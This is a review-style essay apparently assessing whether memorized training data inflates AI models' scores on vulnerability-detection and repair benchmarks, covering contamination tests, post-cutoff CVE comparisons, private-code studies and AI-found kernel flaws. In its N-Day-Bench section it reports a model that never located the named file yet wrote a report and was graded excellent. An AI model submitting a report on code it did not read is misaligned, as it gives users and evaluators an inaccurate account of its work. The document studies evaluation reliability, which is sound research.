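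Memory is unlikely to explain most successful repairs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that many patches stopped the known attack but failed the tests written by the project's developers. Models that were mostly reproducing the developers' own fixes should have passed those tests too. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (2025) proposes a more direct check, which is to give the model the wrong location for the flaw. A model that relies on memory would probably write the known fix anyway.

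All these studies concern writing or repairing code rather than detecting vulnerabilities, and a model that has stored a fix might not recognize the flaw in the old code. Still, the audit makes it hard to argue that recent models retain nothing usable from public security fixes. Its results are consistent with the failed attempts to extract PrimeVul's commit messages, which involved older models. Asking a model to complete a commit message may also reveal less of what it has stored than a task for which the stored code is the natural answer.

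### Testing for exposure when the training data is secret

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for test items. Otherwise, researchers have to infer from a model's behavior whether it trained on a given file. The usual approach is to look at the probability the model assigns to each token in the file, which tends to be higher if the model trained on it. However, simple or repetitive code also gets high probabilities, whether or not the model trained on it.

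*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to measure how well such tests work on code. The organizers chose models with public training data, so they knew the right answers, and collected files from inside and outside that data. To stop entrants from exploiting differences in vocabulary, they kept only files that a simple word-counting program had put in the wrong group. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random training file higher than a random file from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

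The winning method, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, a model the entrants could not practice on. It gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and other signs of a programmer's personal style, and also examines the model's internal activity. The other methods, including three standard ones from the organizers, all scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

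Even the winner would misrank roughly one pair of files in four. That could be enough to estimate whether a model has seen much of a benchmark, but it is weak evidence about any single CVE. Katzy and colleagues note that anyone who wants to be almost certain about each flagged file can flag only a small fraction of them. The competition covered Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust, but not C and C++, which dominate vulnerability datasets. SERSEM also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on the closed commercial models that many studies test.

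Searching a model's output for copied text has a different weakness, because a model can store what a program does and write it out in other words. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorization. They tested it as follows:

1. Take a function that was in a model's training data, and give the model only the function's opening line and the code before it.
2. Have the model write the rest, and have a reference model do the same. The reference is normally an earlier version of the same model, from before it trained on that data.
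3. Have an AI agent run the original function and both new versions on about ten different inputs.
4. Count the function as functionally memorized if the model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text is not a close match, and the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

The reference model is there to separate memory from skill. If both models write an equivalent function, then it was probably easy to guess.

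Across four open models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all these conditions. In the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, comparing text missed 92% of the memorized functions found by running the code. Functions that a model reproduced in this way had an average of 83 differently worded near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. This may matter for vulnerabilities because projects often copy and adapt one another's code.

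The reference model had not been trained on the functions in question, but it lacked other training data too, so some of the difference could come from the newer model being a better programmer. The method also requires an earlier version of the model and knowledge of what it trained on later, which outsiders lack for commercial systems. It can show that checks for copied text miss much of what a model has stored, but not what GPT-5.5 has stored.

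*BenchChecker* (2026) needs only a model's written answers, so it also works on closed models. The study applied it to two benchmarks of general bug fixing and removed the tasks it flagged as contaminated. Success rates for the top ten systems on medium-difficulty tasks then fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025, which the study attributes to newer models handling unfamiliar problems better.

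Another possible explanation is that contamination has become harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, hides signs of earlier contamination from existing detectors. If detectors miss more contaminated tasks in newer models, removing the tasks they do find will lower those models' scores less. A negative result from a detector is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

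### Exposure, usable memory and inflated scores

Exposure means the code, the fix or the answer was in the model's training data or available to it during the test. Usable memory means the model can draw on this material when it answers the test question. A score is inflated if it is higher than it would have been without the exposure. Studies often establish one of these and then draw conclusions about another.

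Models often retain nothing usable from code they saw in training. Every function that Meeus and colleagues tested had been in the models' training data, yet the models reproduced only a few percent of them in ways that the reference models did not. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's size, its training settings and the position of the contaminated data all affected whether the model could use what it had seen.

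Even when a model can use what it remembers about a vulnerability, its score may not be inflated, since it might have found the answer anyway. *JavaVulBench* (2026) compared dates and flagged up to 59% of its test set as possibly known to the strongest commercial models. All four of the strongest models scored higher on the remaining items, perhaps because the flagged vulnerabilities were harder. Memory may still have helped with the flagged items, since a difference in difficulty could hide its effect.

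The clearest way to measure how much leaked test data inflates a model's score is to train the same model with and without that data, as Evertz and colleagues did with CodeT5+. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so they have to rewrite the test code or use vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training cutoff.

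## Testing on bugs disclosed after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a security fix that nobody had written when its training data ended. Researchers can check for memorization by testing a model on CVEs from before and after its training cutoff and comparing the scores. A clear drop on the newer set suggests that the model did better on the older set partly because it had memorized fixes and advisories. This check needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed commercial models.

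Comparing bugs disclosed before and after the cutoff also depends on three assumptions: the researchers have the right cutoff date, the two sets are equally hard, and the newer code is really new to the model.

### Dates, difficulty and old code

Cutoff dates are often estimates. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no exact cutoff for Qwen3, an open model, so they inferred one between late 2024 and early 2025, partly from its release date. Their newer set of vulnerabilities starts in January 2025, so Qwen3 may have been trained on some of them. For CodeLlama, an open model for code, Zibaeirad and Vieira give a cutoff of about September 2022, while *JavaVulBench* uses July 2023.

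A model could have trained on the fix for a CVE published after its training cutoff, because developers may release the fix before the CVE appears.

A drop in score can also come from unfamiliar code. The clearest evidence comes from detectors that researchers fine-tune themselves, because they control the fine-tuning data. *JavaVulBench* holds about 30,600 Java methods (functions) from more than 700 projects, divided into training and test sets in several ways. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.341 when the division was random. It scored almost the same, 0.335, when it was trained on CVEs from before 2023 and tested on CVEs from July 2023 onward. But when none of the test projects were in the training set, it scored only 0.062. If a set of newer CVEs came from unfamiliar projects, a model's score could fall sharply even if it had never memorized a fix.

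Code with a newly disclosed bug is rarely all new. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found nine previously unknown flaws that had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. Models had probably trained on some of that code long before anyone knew about the flaws. Testing on bugs disclosed after the cutoff keeps the fix and the advisory out of the training data, but the model may still recognize the project and file.

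### Linux kernel flaws before and after 2025

Zibaeirad and Vieira designed their kernel benchmark, CWE-Trace, around the before-and-after comparison. They started with 1,020 samples from kernel fix commits. Two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security, samples missing essential code, and CWE categories with only one example. This left 417 CVEs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version, for a total of 834 samples. Of these, 628 date from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. If a flaw involves several functions or a type definition, as in the `tcx.h` example, the sample includes them.

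Eight models judged every sample twice, once without help and once with a hint naming the CWE to look for. Average accuracy was about 44% in both periods.

To show how the models failed, Zibaeirad and Vieira measured directional bias with what they call the Directional Failure Index:

index = (VD + TVD) / 2 − (PV + TPV) / 2

VD is the percentage of vulnerable samples that the model flags without a hint, and TVD is the percentage it flags with one. PV and TPV are the percentages of patched samples that it correctly passes without and with a hint. A model that always answers "vulnerable" has an index of +100, and one that always answers "safe" has an index of −100. For GPT-4.1-mini on the older code:

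(5.7 + 8.0) / 2 − (93.6 + 91.1) / 2 = 6.85 − 92.35 = −85.5

| Model | Accuracy to 2024 (%) | Accuracy in 2025 (%) | Index to 2024 | Index in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 50.2 | 53.9 | +67.8 | +55.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3 | 50.5 | +43.0 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.7 | 51.5 | −41.4 | −53.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 51.5 | −85.5 | −89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 49.8 | +94.8 | +90.8 |
| Mistral | 48.2 | 49.8 | +11.9 | −4.4 |
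| StarCoder2 | 40.8 | 41.3 | −33.1 | −41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3 | 9.5 | −26.9 | −14.1 |

Qwen3-4B scored far below 50% because it gave a verdict on only about a third of the samples, and refusals count as errors. Most of the other models had a strong bias that was similar in both periods.

A model can have an index near zero without being balanced. Without a hint, Mistral flagged 88.2% of the older vulnerable samples and passed only 10.5% of the patched ones. With a hint, it flagged 20.1% and passed 73.9%. These opposite biases nearly cancel out in the index. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had an index of −3.7 because it answered only 4% of the questions.

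### Fine-tuning on known vulnerabilities

Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets, producing 15 more models to test. Two of the three, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1, were among the original eight, and the third was a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 than the one in the table above. Their results show that fine-tuning could reverse a model's bias, although they conclude that the original bias survives. On the older code, Llama 3.1 had an index of −41.4 before fine-tuning, +86.3 after training on a dataset called VDISC, and −92.4 after training on PrimeVul. Its accuracy stayed between 47% and 50% throughout, so fine-tuning didn't make it any better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

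The five fine-tuned versions of the larger DeepSeek-R1 were the only group whose average accuracy fell noticeably on the newer code, from 40.3% to 32.9%. Most of the drop came from models that stopped giving verdicts. The version trained on Devign fell from 46.4% to 22.1% because it gave almost no verdicts on the 2025 samples when it received a hint. Anyone who looked only at accuracy could have mistaken the drop for evidence of strong memorization.

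Fine-tuning also allowed a more direct test of memorization. About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets. If the models had memorized the CVEs they were trained on, their accuracy should have improved more on those than on the rest. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no consistent advantage. Training on the data used for LineVul raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 33.2 points on the CVEs it had seen and 36.0 points on the others, mainly because the model refused less often. The larger DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both groups. Only Llama 3.1 showed the pattern expected from memorization, staying about the same on the CVEs it had seen and getting worse on the others.

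They explain the missing advantage by problems in the training data. They looked at 281 training samples that share a CVE with the benchmark, taken from PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul's data, and describe three problems:

- The datasets include many functions that a fix commit touched or that merely surrounded the flaw. For each flawed function labelled "vulnerable", there were about 51 "safe" labels attached to the same CVE.
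- For 88 of the 281 samples, the CWE category did not match the one the reviewers had assigned.
- In LineVul's data, they checked eight CVEs and found the vulnerable function only in the part held back from training. The model had trained only on safe functions from those CVEs.

A dataset can contain a CVE without containing the function that the benchmark tests, so matching CVE numbers is a poor way to measure what a model was trained on.

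The paper then estimates that about 84% of these samples carry no usable memory signal, but its own numbers don't support this. The estimate combines the 88 samples that have the wrong category with all 49 samples from LineVul's data. Even if these groups don't overlap, they total 137 of the 281 samples, or 49%. A wrong category also doesn't stop a model from remembering that a function is vulnerable. The audit covers only the fine-tuning data, so it can't show whether the original models had memorized kernel fixes during their main training.

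### Whether the kernel test could have found memorization

Seven of the eight original models scored between 40% and 54% in both periods, and the eighth mostly refused to answer, so their scores had little room to fall on newer code.

Testing a model on both the vulnerable and patched versions of each function makes one kind of memorization especially hard to detect. Suppose a model remembers that a function once had a flaw and answers "vulnerable" whenever it recognizes that function. It will be right about the old version and wrong about the patched one, so its accuracy will be 50%. On newer functions that it doesn't recognize, it might guess and also score 50%. The memorization would show up only as more "vulnerable" answers for both versions of the older functions.

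The results lean slightly that way. Without a hint, six of the eight models flagged a larger share of the vulnerable samples in the older set than in the newer one, and seven correctly passed a smaller share of the older set's patched samples. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The older samples are also longer, which may give a model more code to flag.

The number of samples limits what the test could detect. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two periods is √(0.25/628 + 0.25/206), or about 4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about ±8 points, so a five-point memorization advantage could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over eight models doesn't solve this, because they all judged the same code.

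The two sets weren't equally hard either. Vulnerable samples average 109 lines in the set from 2024 and earlier and 61 lines in the 2025 set, and the older set covers 74 CWE categories, compared with 19 in the newer one. This clearly affected the task of naming the exact category. The best of the original models on the 2025 set, GPT-4.1-mini, ranked the right CWE first for 14.71% of the vulnerabilities. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy on this task as below 1.3% without naming a period, but that can't be the upper limit for 2025.

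GPT-4.1-mini's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's list) rose from 5.79% on the older set to 27.55% on the newer one. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of this rise to the newer set having fewer categories. If the newer code was also easier to judge in the yes-or-no tasks, that could have hidden a drop caused by memorization.

CWE-Trace is also limited by the models it tested. Apart from GPT-4.1-mini, whose size is secret, the eight original models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and several date from 2023 or 2024. Current systems do far better on kernel code. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a group of AI agents that searched Linux for flaws allowing users to gain privileges they shouldn't have. In one $1.2 million run, the agents confirmed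 948 such flaws and wrote patches for them. They could investigate the code at length, whereas the models in CWE-Trace had to give a verdict without examples or tools. We can therefore infer little from CWE-Trace's chance-level scores about what frontier models can do with kernel code, or how much those models have memorized.

### Reproducing older and newer flaws

CyberGym avoids some of these problems because an agent has to reproduce each flaw, which it can almost never do by guessing. Its 1,507 vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of them from an existing collection that ended in July 2024, then added 139 more recent ones to check for contamination.

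They divided the vulnerabilities at each model's own cutoff and compared success rates for the four models that had more than 50 newer cases:

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

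None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But the counts are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes in 88 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 21%. GPT-4.1 reproduced eight of the newer flaws, compared with about 14 expected from its success rate on the older ones. A difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in nine, so the data don't show whether GPT-4.1 relied on memorization.

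The agents also received a description of each flaw, usually including its type and approximate location, which is much of what a model might otherwise have remembered from an advisory. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the code, it reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and 5 of the 142 newer ones, which is also 3.5%. Memory should matter more without the description, so the lack of a drop on newer flaws is useful evidence against memorization, though it rests on just five successes.

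Wang and colleagues argue that remembering training data would help a model little, because the reasoning needed to reproduce a flaw isn't publicly available for training. They also cite low success rates as evidence. In mid-2025, the best combination of model and agent succeeded on 22.0% of a 300-task sample, and the best result on the full set was 17.9%.

Newer models have surpassed those scores. In Anthropic's results on the full benchmark from Wang and colleagues, with one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67% and Claude Mythos Preview reached 83%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, reports that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. The argument from low scores therefore no longer works, and the before-and-after results for four older models don't show whether memorization contributed to the rise.

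GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, did much better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws, and better analysis probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects for unreported flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found. The models can't have memorized reports of these flaws, although patterns learned from similar flaws may have helped.

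### Higher scores after the cutoff

In some studies, models do better on newer vulnerabilities. *JavaVulBench* marks every test item as "risky" for a given model if the CVE became public before that model's cutoff, and "clean" if it became public afterward. It then compares the model's F1 on a sample of 200 methods with its F1 on only the clean ones:

| Model | Cutoff used | Share of test set marked risky | F1, all methods | F1, clean methods |
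|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

The accompanying text says all four models did better on the clean methods, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. Apart from any difference in difficulty, the clean set may have included a larger share of vulnerable methods, which raises F1 even when a model is no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

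The differences are also too small to interpret with much confidence. If the sample of 200 resembles the full test set, Claude Sonnet 4's score on clean methods is based on only about 80 methods. The comparison understates any difference between clean methods and the rest, because the score for all methods includes the clean ones.

In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (2026), Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked models how urgently an organization should address a vulnerability, rather than whether code contained one. The models answered four questions about each vulnerability, such as whether attackers were already using it and how much damage it could do. They worked mostly from written descriptions, as only 11 of the 384 vulnerabilities came with the code of a patch.

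Half of the vulnerabilities predated August 2023 and half came after November 2023, on either side of the training cutoffs of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers tried 12 prompt styles and ran every test three times. Average F1 was 0.39 on the older vulnerabilities and 0.44 on the newer ones (p = 0.075), which is weak evidence of a real difference. The significance test also treated 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, although they all used the same vulnerabilities.

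Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the older vulnerabilities were harder because the models had trained on outdated reports about them. For example, early reports may say that nobody is exploiting a flaw, and later ones may say that attackers are. This explanation is plausible for a question about urgency, where the right answer can change over time. It applies less well to detection, since later reports don't change whether an old version of a function contains a flaw. The researchers didn't test the explanation and couldn't inspect the models' training data.

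They also cite a study by Roberts and others that found the drop expected from memorization: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coding problems published after their cutoffs. So the method can detect a difference in at least some kinds of test. Another study they cite, by Cao and others, found that some models completed newer code better than older code. Cao's team suggested that AI had written much of the newer code, which made it easier for other models to predict. If so, newer code may be easier for reasons unrelated to security.

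### Keeping the test newer than the model

Any fixed set of vulnerabilities eventually becomes too old for this comparison. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the benchmark has no post-cutoff group for a model whose training data extend beyond that month. CyberGym has also been public since June 2025, and later models may have trained on material about it.

The security company depthfirst found that some of the failures that remain among high-scoring systems on CyberGym came from descriptions that didn't match the patches or from restrictions in the test setup. It argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may therefore mean little. depthfirst has an interest in moving people away from CyberGym, since its *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) announced a competing benchmark. But errors in the test do make it harder to distinguish the best systems, and a small memorization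 effect among them would be just as hard to find.

*N-Day-Bench*, launched by the developer mufeedvh in April 2026, tries to stay ahead of training data by collecting new cases every month. An "n-day" is a vulnerability that is already public, as opposed to a "zero-day", which its developers don't yet know about. The test works as follows:

1. Select recent security advisories from GitHub for projects with at least 10,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and drop the ambiguous ones.
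2. Retrieve each project as it stood just before the fix.
3. Have one AI agent read the advisory and write an answer key.
4. Give the model under test 24 commands to explore the code and write a report. It gets a hint about where the dangerous operation happens, but never sees the fix.
5. Have another AI agent grade the report without knowing which model wrote it.

In the April run, 47 of 1,000 advisories passed the selection, according to AI Beat, a technology blog. The scores out of 100 were 83.93 for GPT-5.4, 80.13 for GLM-5.1, 79.95 for Claude Opus 4.6, 77.18 for Kimi K2.5 and 68.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were frontier models at the time, and their high scores suggest they could do useful work on recent flaws. With only 47 cases, though, the differences between the top four may be due to chance.

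Readers who examined the public logs found serious problems with the grading. In one case, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the instructions. GPT-5.4 gave up and got no credit, while Claude Opus 4.6 used all 24 commands, then wrote a report anyway and got the grade "excellent". The reader who noticed this guessed that the model had drawn on similar code or vulnerabilities from its training data. In another case, GLM-5.1 got 93 points for a report that another reader judged wrong. Using new vulnerabilities doesn't help if the grader accepts a plausible report from a model that never read the code.

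Every case in the test also contained a vulnerability, so a model faced no penalty for assuming there was one. When a reader pointed this out, mufeedvh agreed and promised to include false-alarm rates starting with the next run.

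## Testing on private code and newly found bugs

A model can't have memorized a fix that is newer than its training data, but it may still know the project. Private code avoids both problems if its owner has never published the code or the bug reports, but researchers rarely get access to it. They can also test a model on a flaw that only its finder knows about, or have the model search for flaws that nobody has reported.

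### One commercial system and 100 public flaws

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compares five models on public and private Java code. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and at CQSE, which makes Teamscale, a commercial tool for monitoring code quality. The private test used Teamscale's own source code, which has more than 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. Teamscale's developers keep an internal record of each security bug and the commits that fixed it, and the researchers used 35 of these bugs, all confirmed by security experts. The public test used 100 CVEs from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of vulnerable open-source projects.

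The test worked the same way for both sets:

1. Take a version of the project that contains the flaw.
2. Give the model the full text of every file that the fix later changed.
3. Tell the model to act as a security expert, list any vulnerabilities it finds, and name the methods involved in each. The prompt asks it to avoid false alarms without missing anything, and allows an empty list.
4. Count the flaw as found if any reported vulnerability includes at least one method that the fix changed.
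5. Count each reported vulnerability that includes none of those methods as a false alarm.

The model gets the right files, so it doesn't have to search a whole project. It also doesn't have to explain the flaw, so it can get credit for naming the right method for the wrong reason.

All five models did worse on the private code:

| Model | Precision, public | Precision, private | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, private | F1, public | F1, private |
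|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average F1 fell by a little over 20 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, the drops in precision, F1 and detection rate were all statistically significant at the 5% level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drops were significant only for precision and F1, and GPT-4o's only for precision and detection rate. None of Gemini 1.5 Pro's drops was significant.

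That makes 15 significance tests, and a few could be positive by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only four results would remain significant: o3-mini's precision and all three measures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, every measure fell for every model, so the private flaws were probably harder for these models to find, though why is still an open question.

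### Whether contamination explains the drop

Dozono and colleagues call their results "strong evidence" that contamination inflates scores on public code. They also warn that Teamscale is a single system and could be an outlier, for example if its flaws are unusually complex or its subject matter is unusually difficult for language models.

The private set also has a different mix of flaws. The researchers sorted the flaws into two broad classes: access control, where a program lets someone reach something they shouldn't, and injection, where a program treats outside input as commands or code. The public set has 46 access control flaws and 54 injection flaws, and the private set has 25 and 10. This difference can't explain the drop, because the models were better at finding access control flaws in the public code, and those flaws make up a larger share of the private set. If the public set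 had the private set's mix, the average detection rate on public code would rise from 67% to about 70%, compared with 45% on the private code.

However, the classes are too broad for a fair comparison. All 46 public access control flaws are path traversal flaws (CWE-22), in which a program fails to keep file names within a permitted folder. Teamscale's flaws have no CWE categories, and its 25 access control flaws could include different mistakes, such as a missing permission check. GPT-4o's F1 on access control fell from 0.80 on the public set to 0.45 on the private set, while its F1 on injection rose from 0.63 to 0.67. Contamination could have helped GPT-4o more with access control than with injection, but the public access control flaws could also have been easier to find because they were familiar and repetitive. The injection result is based on only ten private flaws, of which GPT-4o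 found seven and Gemini 1.5 Pro found one.

Teamscale's flaws may also be harder because its developers review one another's code and run static analyzers. These checks presumably catch many simple mistakes before anyone records them as security bugs. Some of the public projects may have had less scrutiny.

The scoring rule adds another difficulty. A model needs to name only one of the methods that the fix changed, so a fix that changed many methods is easier to hit by luck. If the files contain M methods, the fix changed k of them, and a model names m methods at random, then

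chance of a hit = 1 − C(M − k, m) / C(M, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 methods and five guesses, the chance is 5% if the fix changed one method and 42% if it changed ten. The paper doesn't report how many methods the fixes changed in either set. If public fixes tended to change more methods, perhaps because they included unrelated edits, the public scores would be higher even without any contamination.

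File length could affect precision in a similar way, since longer files would give a model more code to flag. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o raised about 37 false alarms on the 100 public samples and 24 on the 35 private ones, which is nearly twice as many per sample on the private code. Some of these false alarms may also describe real flaws that aren't in the record.

Even if public exposure caused the drop, the models may not have memorized any vulnerabilities. They may have been more familiar with the public projects and the libraries those projects use, which would make the code easier to analyze. Dozono and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ahmed and others that compared how well models completed and summarized open- and closed-source code. The models did significantly worse on closed-source code in C++ but not in C#, so private code isn't always harder for them.

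### A date split that came too early

Dozono and colleagues also divided the public CVEs by date, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onward. GPT-4o's detection rate was 80% on the older group and 58% on the newer one, and o3-mini's fell from 73% to 47%. Both drops were statistically significant, as was o3-mini's drop in F1. The other three models showed no significant differences, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a detection rate of 42% in both groups. The researchers call these results inconclusive and say this may be because new CVEs can involve old code and newer code can be written with AI's help.

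The split also comes too early to show how the models perform on flaws disclosed after their training cutoffs. The five models have cutoffs between October 2023 and October 2024, and only one of the 19 newer CVEs dates from 2024. Both Claude models could therefore have trained on at least 18 of the 19, and the other three models on any that appeared in the first nine months of 2023. The comparison is mostly between older public CVEs and slightly newer ones.

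The newer group is also small, with 19 flaws. GPT-4o found 11 of them, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

A better comparison would use several private systems and match each private flaw with public flaws that have the same exact CWE and similar amounts of code and numbers of changed methods. It would also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on memory. For instance, researchers could run a static analyzer on both sets, since it can't have memorized any CVEs. If its detection rate fell as much as the models' did, the private flaws would probably just be harder to find. Testing the patched versions would also help.

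Private test sets are difficult to check or reuse. CQSE offers its data to individual research groups on request but won't publish it, partly because publication could put the flaws into future training data.

### A flaw that only its finder knew about

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing models on a flaw in ksmbd, the public Linux kernel code that shares files over a network. Heelan had found the flaw without AI, and its details weren't public yet, so the models couldn't have memorized a report or a fix.

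Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 a short explanation of ksmbd and about 3,300 lines of code, which included everything needed to understand the flaw. He asked the model to look for use-after-free flaws and to prefer reporting nothing to raising a false alarm. The model had no tools and couldn't run the code. He repeated the test 100 times.

The o3 model found the flaw in eight runs, reported no bug in 66, and raised 28 false alarms, by Heelan's count. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so there may be a small counting error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. The difference between eight and three could easily be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five.

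Repeated runs show that a model can find a flaw in some runs but miss it in most. At a success rate of 8%, ten runs would have a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but they would also produce about three false alarms. Someone who didn't already know about the flaw would have to check every report.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, which included more of ksmbd's functions. o3 found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs. But its other reports included a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, now tracked as CVE-2025-37899. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

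Some of o3's reports suggest that it was doing more than matching a familiar pattern. Heelan had proposed a repair for the original flaw, but realized it wasn't enough when he read o3's report on the new one. o3 had already identified this problem in some earlier reports, though it had made the same mistake as Heelan in others. Seeing why the repair would fail requires working out how the repaired code would behave.

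The experiment covers only one known flaw, and the prompt named the right kind of weakness. Heelan reports no runs on correctly repaired code, so we don't know how often o3 would have reported the same flaw after it was fixed. The models are also old. But the design rules out memorization of the answer without relying on a training cutoff, and few studies report the results of 100 identical runs.

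### What Mythos's discoveries can show

A model that finds an unreported flaw can't be repeating a CVE record. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as a reason for testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview on new flaws. The model had mostly reached the top of existing benchmarks, and it was hard to tell whether its success on known vulnerabilities came from new ability or memory. When they asked it to write attacks for a set of known Linux flaws, for example, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

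To look for new flaws, the team put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a report. The team ran many copies of the model on different files and had another copy review the reports. One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have tested heavily with random inputs.

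These results are strong evidence that the model can do more than repeat published answers, but what it learned about other flaws may still have helped. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". A model that learned about a mistake fixed in one project might find the same mistake in another. Human experts do this too, as the researchers point out, and confirming that the mistake matters in the new program still requires some analysis. But a model that depends on familiar patterns may do much worse on unusual flaws, which a list of successful discoveries won't show.

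Mythos Preview could run each program to test its guesses. As with CyberGym, its successes are therefore weaker evidence of how well it understands code from reading alone.

A finding also has to be new to rule out memory as the explanation. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of flaws found by its Claude models, including Mythos Preview. Its count of valid findings includes real flaws that had already been reported. A model could have seen some of those reports in training, so the count overstates how many findings memory can't explain.

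By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to developers, 3,225 of them without this outside review. Developers had patched 629, and 230 of the findings had CVEs. Developers need time to fix vulnerabilities, so a finding without a patch isn't necessarily wrong.

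The 94.2% precision applies to the reviewed findings and may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that seem serious. At an earlier count, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, the software security company that compiled those figures, noted that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample.

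Mythos's severity ratings are mixed evidence of its understanding. Carlini and colleagues report that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update from May reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were high or critical. Help Net Security reports that, among 27 findings that had received CVEs, 14 of the model's ratings differed from later ratings, and 13 of those were too high.

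One of these was a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long tasks. Mythos rated it critical, but Temporal's developers rated it low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The flaw was real, but Mythos overrated its severity, which depended on how people use the software as well as on the code.

### More flaws in the Linux kernel

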